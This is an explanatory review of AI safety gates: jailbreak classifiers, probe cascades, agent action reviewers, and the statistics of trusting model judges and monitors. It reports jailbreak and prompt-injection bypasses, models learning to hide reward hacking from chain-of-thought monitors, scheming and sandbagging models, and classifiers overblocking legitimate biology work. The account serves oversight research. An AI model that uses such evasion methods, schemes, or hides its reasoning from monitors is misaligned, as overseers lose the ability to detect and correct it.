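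On short prompts, all five look about equally good. A developer who tested only those could have deployed a classifier that misses nearly nine in ten attacks inside long documents. Training an attention probe on long prompts also fixed the problem. That probe missed 1.34% of long attacks, but training was 22 times as expensive. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products.

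### Cascades

A cascade gives easy cases to a cheap classifier and doubtful ones to a more expensive judge. The version that Kramár and colleagues tested has two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, allow the prompt;
- if it is at or above τ₂, block the prompt;
- if it is in between, ask a language model.

Moving the thresholds apart sends more cases to the language model. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. Beyond some point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse, because the probe was better at the clear cases.

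In another common design, the first stage can allow a case or pass it on, but can't block it. A false alarm at the first stage then costs some computation and doesn't bother the user, so the developer can make that stage very sensitive. The average cost per case is

cost of first stage + share passed on × cost of second stage.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade built at Anthropic. Its first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43. The first stage accounts for 77% of that because it processes all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe reduces the first stage's compute to almost zero. The probe passed on 5.5% of traffic, for a total of about 0.055, and the researchers report that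 this system used roughly an eighth as much compute as the first cascade.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic developed Constitutional Classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. The main concern was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of rules about what is allowed that Anthropic uses to generate artificial training examples.

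The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also added 23.7% to computing costs and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries.

Its weakness was that neither classifier checked the whole exchange. Users could hide a request by splitting it into pieces, or get an answer whose meaning was clear only alongside the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request, then reduced the computation it needed with the two cascades. In the table, a "high-risk vulnerability" is a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

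| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production queries refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

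In the last system, the final score for a doubtful exchange is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running a model.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without letting it block anything. It counts every query the system would have refused, including any that deserved refusal. The drop from 0.38% slightly overstates the newest design's improvement, since the version of the older design in the table already refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

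The improvement in security is also less certain than it appears from the rates. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on all eight questions. However, participants in the test of the two-classifier cascade found none either, and expert testers outside that programme found universal jailbreaks for it, with considerable effort and automated tools.

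#### Judging an answer before it is finished

A classifier that screens answers has to judge them while the model is still writing, but its training labels describe complete exchanges. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to become dangerous. Ordinary training would teach the classifier to give that paragraph a 50% chance of being harmful, because half of the answers containing it are labeled harmful.

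Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving most weight to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. The weight of the loss at token t is

w_t = e^(z_t) ÷ (sum of e^z over all tokens),

where z_t is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens. If three positions score −3, −3 and 2, their weights are 0.7%, 0.7% and 98.7%. The probe can call the opening harmless at almost no cost, even in an answer that turns out badly. In a harmless answer, the same weighting heavily penalises a single confident false alarm, which is appropriate because one flag is enough to stop the answer.

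### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a particular folder and run local commands. In the default mode, it has to ask the user before acting outside the sandbox. Many requests are for routine actions such as network calls, so people approve them without reading, or turn the restrictions off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of users at OpenAI let the agent run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

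Auto-review instead sends these requests to a second agent, which considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. An illustrative snapshot of internal use shows what happens to 10,000 actions.

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---:|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review | 720 |
| Approved | 713 |
| Denied | 7 |
| Denied, then continued by a safer route | 4 |
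| Denied, then stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the agent would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

The reviewer, GPT-5.4 Thinking on a low reasoning setting, gives the agent its reasons for a denial. In more than half of cases, the agent then finds an acceptable way to continue. The software stops the agent after repeated denials, and OpenAI watches for attempts to game the reviewer.

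On artificial cases of overeager behaviour, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible deletions, Auto-review denied 90.3% of the actions it should have. For prompt injections aimed at running hostile code or stealing data, recall was 99.3%. It fell to 90.2% when the researchers included all attack categories, though they considered many of the extra misses too minor to block. On the hard part of MonitoringBench, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the trajectories. This measure is more lenient because a trajectory counts as caught even if the first rejection comes after several harmful actions.

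Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. If some users approved requests without reading them, the other 0.9% can't all be false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect any system of this kind to offer guarantees.

### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and its auto mode checks actions in three tiers. The first allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with anything the user has specifically permitted. The second allows edits to files inside the project, because the programmer can inspect and undo them. The third sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

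Anthropic also tested the classifier's two stages on artificial attempts to leak data. The table sets those results beside the error rates given earlier.

| Test set | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but the drawbacks of every change it tried outweighed the benefits.

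The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so instructions planted in a file can't reach it directly. But if the agent tries to cancel a particular job, the classifier can't check whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up. A version that read only the commands missed even fewer dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

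Three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, hand control back to the user.

#### What happens in 100,000 actions

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, so 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier blocks 83 of these and lets 17 through. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. Only 83 of its about 483 blocks are correct, a precision of 17%.

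| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Correct blocks | Misses | False blocks | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 2% |

The gate can still be useful. A false block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent reads the reason and finds another way. The second stage also looks worthwhile. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions. Adding the second prevents about 8,100 of those interruptions but misses about ten more dangerous actions, so whether it is worth adding depends on what those ten actions do.

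The number of misses is the least certain figure, because it comes from only 52 cases. A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of them. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p in n cases is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For p = 9/52 this gives 0.196 ± 0.102, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The 17 misses in the example could therefore be between 9 and 30. The false positive rate is based on 10,000 actions, and the same formula gives a range of about 290 to 540 false blocks.

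The interval is also valid only if the 52 cases are typical. They come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

#### Auto mode against human reviewers

Whether an error rate of 17% is poor depends on how careful people are in practice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this. The company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

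Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89%) and the testers blocked 143 (13.6%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers did worse partly because they got tired. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

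The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment on code that wasn't theirs, and may have cared less than a programmer whose own database was at risk. But real users don't seem much more attentive, since they approve 97% of permission prompts. They do, however, reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can be critical when there are fewer decisions to make. The study also included only dangerous commands, so it can't show how often auto mode would have blocked harmless ones. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

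Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned a prompt-injection test from a company called Trajectory Labs, with 72 scenarios run ten times each. No attack succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is a poor comparison of the two gates because almost no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without auto mode (0.09% on average). Auto-review lowered the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%, stopping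 roughly 70% of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI has updated Auto-review since the test.

### Where gates fail

#### Overblocking

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked, because it could not yet separate dangerous questions from useful ones reliably enough. A blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this lowered Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank from second to 94th.

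*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports about 85% fewer biology-related blocks after Anthropic rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. Requests involving professional research in areas such as virology still went to the weaker model.

In June, Anthropic retrained its cybersecurity classifier after researchers at Amazon reported a way to get past it. The new version blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because of a policy change that lets people search for software vulnerabilities. A lower block rate therefore doesn't prove that a classifier has become more accurate.

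#### Unfamiliar inputs

Gemini's early probes failed on long prompts because of an accidental gap in their training data, but attackers look for such gaps on purpose. When Kramár and colleagues had another model disguise harmful requests, their selected probe missed 42.46% of them, compared with 8.58% of ordinary short attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%. The researchers conclude that their methods do little against attackers who adapt.

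Developers can fix the gaps they learn about. Apollo Research spent two weeks attacking auto mode with artificial cases, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mostly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

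#### Harm in harmless-looking steps

A classifier that judges each piece separately can allow every part of something harmful. Anthropic's exchange classifier reduces this problem by reading a question and its answer together. Attacks that begin innocently and develop over several turns are still difficult to detect. The selected Gemini probe missed 26.25% of these attacks, although its training data included examples of them.

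Attackers get less accurate answers from the model when they use this kind of evasion. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond with two such methods, and its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worried them because it suggests that someone could find a method that reduces accuracy even less.

An agent can spread harm over several actions without meaning to hide anything. It may write a script in one step and run it in another with a command that looks routine. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge what the script would do, based on what the agent wrote earlier in the session. A chain of joined commands counts as one action for the same reason.

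#### What never reaches the gate

A gate's published recall covers only the cases it sees. The share of all harmful actions that it stops is

share of harmful actions that reach the gate × recall.

In OpenAI's snapshot, 92.8% of actions stayed inside the sandbox and went unreviewed. Most were surely harmless, and the sandbox limits the damage they could do. But if a third of the harmful actions took place inside the sandbox, Auto-review, with its 90.3% recall, would catch only about 60% of all harmful actions.

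Users also create gaps in coverage. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in June 2026 started with permission checks switched off. Auto mode ignores any standing permission broad enough to run arbitrary code, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise run without the classifier checking them. But this doesn't protect sessions that don't use auto mode.

Some threats fall outside what a classifier is meant to block. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited and high-risk requests, block some low-risk requests as a safety margin, and allow benign ones. Fraud without malware and cheating in games belong to none of these groups, although other classifiers cover some of these cases. A 99% block rate for one jailbreak in one group therefore doesn't measure how well classifiers block fraud.

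### What the error rates leave out about the model

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Mythos is for approved organisations whose work those safeguards would obstruct. Mythos might answer a dangerous request that Fable's safeguards block. The safeguards' error rates help predict how much harm each product allows, but the model's aims are the same in both.

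The number of actions a classifier blocks is a poor guide to an agent's aims, because it depends heavily on the classifier. For instance, the second stage of Claude Code's classifier removed most of the false blocks, though the agent had behaved identically. Even a correct block doesn't show why the agent proposed the action, because the classifier should block a dangerous action whatever the reason. Anthropic lists four possible reasons: the agent is too eager to help, it has made an honest mistake, an attacker has misled it, or it is pursuing a goal of its own.

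A long run of approvals does not rule out scheming. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a defence against it, because a model that hides its intentions could make requests that look harmless or act where the reviewer can't see. They recommend also monitoring the chain of thought, which may reveal a bad intention behind a command that any reviewer would allow. Reviewing actions remains useful because it can stop a harmful command even when the model conceals its reasoning.

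## What each verdict is evidence of

Much of the evidence about whether a model is safe enough to release consists of other models' verdicts. A verdict deserves more weight if the judge played no part in training the model. Agreement among several judges deserves more weight if they tend to make different mistakes.

### What a passed test is worth

The argument for keeping a test out of training has three steps.

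1. Passing a test is evidence of safety only to the extent that safe models pass it more often than unsafe ones.
2. Training a model to pass the test raises the pass rate of safe and unsafe models alike.
3. Once nearly all models of both kinds pass, a pass is almost worthless as evidence.

The first step follows from Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply to odds (a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9):

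odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of safe models ÷ pass rate of unsafe models).

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If all models, safe and unsafe, pass a test, the ratio is 1 and a pass leaves the odds unchanged.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses a simple example that the researcher Matt MacDermott gave in March 2025. A developer has a list of training ideas, but only 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that wants what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. If the developer trains 1,000 models, these are the results:

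| | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All models | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Models that pass, with the test kept out of training | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Models that pass after training on the test | 100 | 900 | 10% |

The last row assumes that the test is easy to get around, meaning that a small change to the weights of any misaligned model that fails would let it pass while remaining misaligned. If so, penalizing failure removes the signs that the test detects without changing the model's aims. Similarly, if a driving examiner always uses the same route and local driving schools teach it, learners can pass without being able to drive well elsewhere.

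A test kept out of training may still distinguish poorly between aligned and misaligned models. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, the odds that a passing model is aligned are 2 to 99, a probability of about 2%. The developer will almost certainly end up with a misaligned model whether or not they train on the test.

The likelihood ratio is also hard to measure, because developers have few models they know to be unsafe. They can make some by deliberately training models to have hidden faults, but this has the same limitation as testing a monitor on planted cases. A capable model may also pass because it recognises the test, in which case unsafe models will pass often even though nobody has trained them on the test.

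### When training on the test pays

The second step of the argument leaves out the possibility that training on a test makes some unsafe models safe. The table below adds invented figures to MacDermott's example for how many misaligned models the training makes safe.

| Use of the test | Models aligned before the test | Passing models that are aligned | Average number of models trained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
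| Kept out of training | 10% | 50% | 5.6 |
| Training repairs no models | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Training repairs half of the misaligned models | 55% | 55% | 1 |
| Training repairs 80% of the misaligned models | 82% | 82% | 1 |

If training repairs half of the misaligned models, the developer does slightly better than with validation alone and needs only one training run instead of five or six. Refusing to train on a good judge can therefore be a costly mistake.

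The developer sees the same result in each of the last three rows, a single model that passes. The training may have worked very well or not at all, and the developer can no longer use the test to find out which. Passing a second test that had the same error rates but was kept out of training would raise the chance of alignment from 10% to 50% if the training had repaired nothing, and from 55% to 92% if it had repaired half.

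### Trying again until a model passes

A developer who keeps a test out of training can still discard each model that fails and train another. This selection can be harmless. In MacDermott's example, every attempt uses a new idea drawn at random, so the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned however many attempts it took.

The result changes if the attempts are variations on one model. Suppose the developer makes up to 20 small adjustments that don't affect the model's aims, and each version of a misaligned model has an independent 10% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. An aligned model is almost certain to pass, so a model that passes now has only about an 11% chance of being aligned. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends heavily on how far back the developer goes before retraining.

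Failures are also evidence about whether the developer's ideas work. Suppose it is equally likely that 20% of the ideas work and that none do, for an average of 10%. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. If ten models fail and the eleventh passes, its chance is only 19%, because the ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work and that the pass was a mistake.

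Developers also use test results to decide what to try next. This helps if they learn why a model failed, but they may instead drift towards training methods that suit the test. They run a similar risk if they pick the model with the highest score instead of the first that passes. In Ward and colleagues' experiment, for example, the top-ranked model cheated in ways the monitor couldn't detect.

### The dispute over training against monitors

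Safety researchers disagree most sharply about monitors that read a model's reasoning or activations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in 2022 that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, calls training against these monitors "the most forbidden technique" and thinks developers should train only on a model's final output. Both worry that such training will leave developers without the monitors' evidence when they most need it.

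In the best-known supporting experiment, from 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and used a chain-of-thought monitor to penalise reward hacking. The model learned to hack without making it obvious in its reasoning.

#### The case for keeping monitors out

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* states the objection mathematically. It divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers and strong schemers. Schemers secretly pursue their own aims. The monitor sometimes catches weak schemers but never strong ones.

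Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, a 40% chance of being a weak schemer and a 10% chance of being a strong schemer. If training removes the weak schemers and does nothing else, the chance of an aligned model rises to 50 ÷ 60, or 83%, but the chance of a strong schemer also rises, from 10% to 17%.

For training to reduce that risk, it has to favour aligned models over strong schemers. Let R be the factor by which training multiplies the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers. The chance of a strong schemer falls only if

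R > 1 + P(weak schemer) ÷ P(aligned).

In this example R must exceed 1.8. With R at 3, the chance of a strong schemer falls to about 6%. The formula also implies that when a monitor catches more of a developer's candidate models scheming, the training has to be better to be worth doing, because more weak schemers could turn into strong ones.

Nobody knows how to measure R reliably. A developer could train against some monitors and check the result with others, but this works only if the monitors make different mistakes. A commenter on the post adds that companies have an incentive to say training has fixed a problem, and that outsiders will struggle to show otherwise once the most obvious monitor stops flagging anything.

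#### The case for using them

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, points out that all alignment training pushes a model towards some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already train models this way using judges that read outputs, and he sees no reason in principle to treat activations differently. A judge that reads activations might detect whether a model behaved well for the right reasons, which its output may not show.

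Some experiments support him. According to *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, researchers at the safety organisation FAR trained models against lie detectors in a setting where human raters preferred lies they hadn't noticed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, or when training kept the model close to an honest original, the models lied less than 25% of the time.

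Anthropic found something similar when it trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to get past a monitor that read only the output, or one that relied on the reasoning, but this no longer helped when it faced both. The result of Baker and colleagues may also be less general than it looks. Their monitor had no access to the agent's actions, so the agent only had to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. If the monitor had also read the actions, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

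Refusing to act on a monitor's findings also has drawbacks. If a model often does slightly careless work on purpose, the bad work continues, and the developer learns little from watching another thousand instances. Instead of only penalising what the monitor caught, a developer can close the loophole in the task, or have a judge describe the misbehaviour in general terms and train the model on a principle that rules it out.

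#### Where this leaves a developer

The two sides are closer than they sound, since neither position supports using every available judge in training. Bronson Schoen, who criticised Nanda's argument, says the important thing is having a detector that training hasn't affected. Nanda replies that interpretability offers many detectors, and some may keep working when others fail.

The experiments support training against a judge only if it already catches most of the misbehaviour. In the lie-detector study, the researchers could measure how much the detector caught because they knew which statements were lies. A developer looking for scheming usually can't measure this, and so may not know whether training will produce honesty or evasion. It is therefore sensible to keep the judge that would be hardest to replace out of training. For most current models, that is the chain-of-thought monitor.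 It is also sensible to train against other judges only with a good independent check.

A judge kept out of training is not always a good check. In Wong and colleagues' experiment, language models whose verdicts were not used in training lost almost as much accuracy as the monitor whose verdicts were. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* explains that training on outputs alone can also make a model's reasoning look safer. A held-out judge's value as a check depends partly on whether it shares the blind spots of the judge used in training.

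### Judges that share blind spots

Suppose that two judges miss a share m₁ and m₂ of bad cases. The share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for pairs of models that accept the same false claim. If each judge misses 10%, the square root is 0.09, and the results are

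- 1% if the errors are independent (ρ = 0),
- 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5% if ρ = 0.5, and
- 10% if the judges always miss the same cases (ρ = 1).

The second judge would catch nine in ten of the cases the first one misses if their errors were independent, but it catches fewer than half when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The correlation also changes how much a developer can conclude when a model passes two tests. In MacDermott's example, passing one test raises the chance that the model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise it to 90%. If the two tests' results instead have a correlation of 0.5 within each group, 85.5% of aligned models and 5.5% of misaligned ones pass both. Passing both then raises the chance of alignment to only 63%.

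#### How alike models' mistakes are

Real judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that n judges are worth is roughly

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide as much evidence as 2.18 independent judges. Adding more similar judges would never raise that number above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

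Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the shared mistakes may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared mistakes on questions about law. When several models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

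Panels of judges can still help. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, found that 21 judge configurations were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they did better than any single one. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for the same model.

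Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing judges from different model families, as is commonly advised, may achieve very little. They had 15 open models assess the same claims and used probes to read each model's judgment from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

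The formula helps explain why. For two judges that each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each judge's miss rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces the joint miss rate to 2.0%. A developer choosing a second judge should therefore care at least as much about its accuracy as about who made it.

#### Similar models and stronger models

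Judges also tend to favour models that resemble them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

Two models that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly would agree on 82% of them by chance. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

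Nine judges then marked free-form answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. Using a judge from another company avoids the most obvious favouritism, but the judge may still favour models that make the same mistakes it does.

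Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a problem for oversight because people will depend more on AI judges as models' mistakes become harder to spot. The models are now old and were compared on multiple-choice tests, so the trend may not hold for current agents. The study also couldn't show that similarity itself caused judges to give higher marks.

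#### Finding shared mistakes

Judges can agree because they share a mistake, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. They ask each judge separately about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If both judges accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same claim.

This check gives only a minimum for how often two judges are wrong together. Suppose two judges both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true one. The check finds only those six. In the other four, both judges consistently give the wrong answer, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. In some sets, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could establish only 11%. Training judges to be consistent makes the check less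 useful, because they then make more of the mistakes it can't find.

These experiments measure errors on fixed material. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that good results on such material don't replace testing a judge on a model trained against it. Averaging several judges' scores removes their individual errors but keeps any error they all share, and training can push the judged model towards that shared error. For larger panels, the correlation between each pair of judges isn't enough to calculate how often all of them will be wrong together.

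### Models that judge their own work

A model that reviews its own work has the same blind spots it had when producing it, and its conversation with the user can make it even more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and agents' actions. Each model saw the same material either in a new conversation, as if the user had supplied it, or in the conversation where the model had apparently just produced it.

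In the second case, models often rated the same work as safer or more correct. When they assessed code patches in a new conversation, they rated a randomly chosen working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when they rated a patch in the same response in which they wrote it, mostly because they rated failing patches too highly. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that followed malicious instructions planted in the code.

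Telling a model that it had written something made little difference by itself. The bias came mainly from where the work appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had written the work. Letting models reason more didn't reliably reduce the bias.

Developers can miss this bias if they test a judge on fixed examples written by other models or by people, because the judge will look reliable in the test but do worse on its own work. Starting a new conversation for each review is a simple precaution, and OpenAI does this in effect when it treats writing code and reviewing it as separate tasks for one model. This should reduce the leniency, but the reviewer will still tend to miss whatever the writer didn't know.

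### What each role adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It usually has to show both that a model is unlikely to try to cause serious harm and that safeguards would probably stop it if it tried. The four roles support different parts of this argument.

| Role | Claim its verdicts can support | What else the claim depends on | What to record about past use |
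|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Training rewarded the intended behaviour | Known flaws in the scoring, and whether the model exploited them | Which training runs used it, and what it could read |
| Critic | A particular piece of work has a fault, or probably has no serious one | Evidence for each finding, and recall when it finds nothing | Whether the writer trained on its verdicts or shares its weights |
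| Monitor | A kind of misbehaviour is rare in actual use | Recall for that behaviour, and the share of activity covered | Whether its alerts, or the reasoning it reads, affected any reward |
| Classifier | Safeguards would stop a harmful output or action | Recall against attempts to get past it, and the share of actions that reach it | Whether developers trained or chose models to reduce the number of blocks |

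For every role, the record should also state whether developers used the verdicts to choose between models or training methods, and whether the verdicts helped train any earlier model that the new one imitates. Developers should note which judges share a base model or training data, because a held-out judge closely related to the reward model is only partly held out.

Training a model against a judge weakens the judge's passes as evidence much more than its failures. A security hole that a critic finds and anyone can reproduce is real, whether or not the critic was used in training. If a model still misbehaves after being trained to avoid a monitor's alerts, that is a serious warning. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on how independent the judge is and what share of real problems it catches.

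A probe's alert is harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internals alone is unlikely to persuade a company to withdraw the model. The alert would be more useful as a guide in searching for bad behaviour that people can see and understand.

#### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how these kinds of evidence fit together. Its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings makes eight main claims, including that unknown, severe misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how it trained the current models, and an alignment assessment.

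Evidence about reward models is mainly useful for examining training. Monitoring how Anthropic's staff use its models helps show what misbehaviour Anthropic already knows about. Sandboxes, blocking classifiers and pull request reviews support the claim that safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that is known or that appears only in certain contexts. For unknown misalignment that appears in all contexts, Anthropic makes the weaker claim that prevention is "somewhat likely".

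The report's opening claim is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. Much of the rest of the report depends on this claim. A model that could deceive both the assessment and the monitors would produce clean results however misaligned it was, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 even if nobody had trained on any of the tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

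The two halves of the argument also need to fail independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a misaligned model has a 5% chance of having passed the assessment, and that safeguards fail to stop 40% of misaligned models. Multiplying the two numbers gives a 2% risk. But a model that has passed the assessment despite being misaligned may also be unusually good at evading monitors. If safeguards fail to stop 90% of such models, the risk is 4.5%.

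In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic says monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberately poor performance), overtly malicious actions or long-term strategic deception by Mythos 5.1. The strength of this evidence depends on the monitor's recall (the share of such behaviour it catches), which would be low for a model that is good at hiding it.

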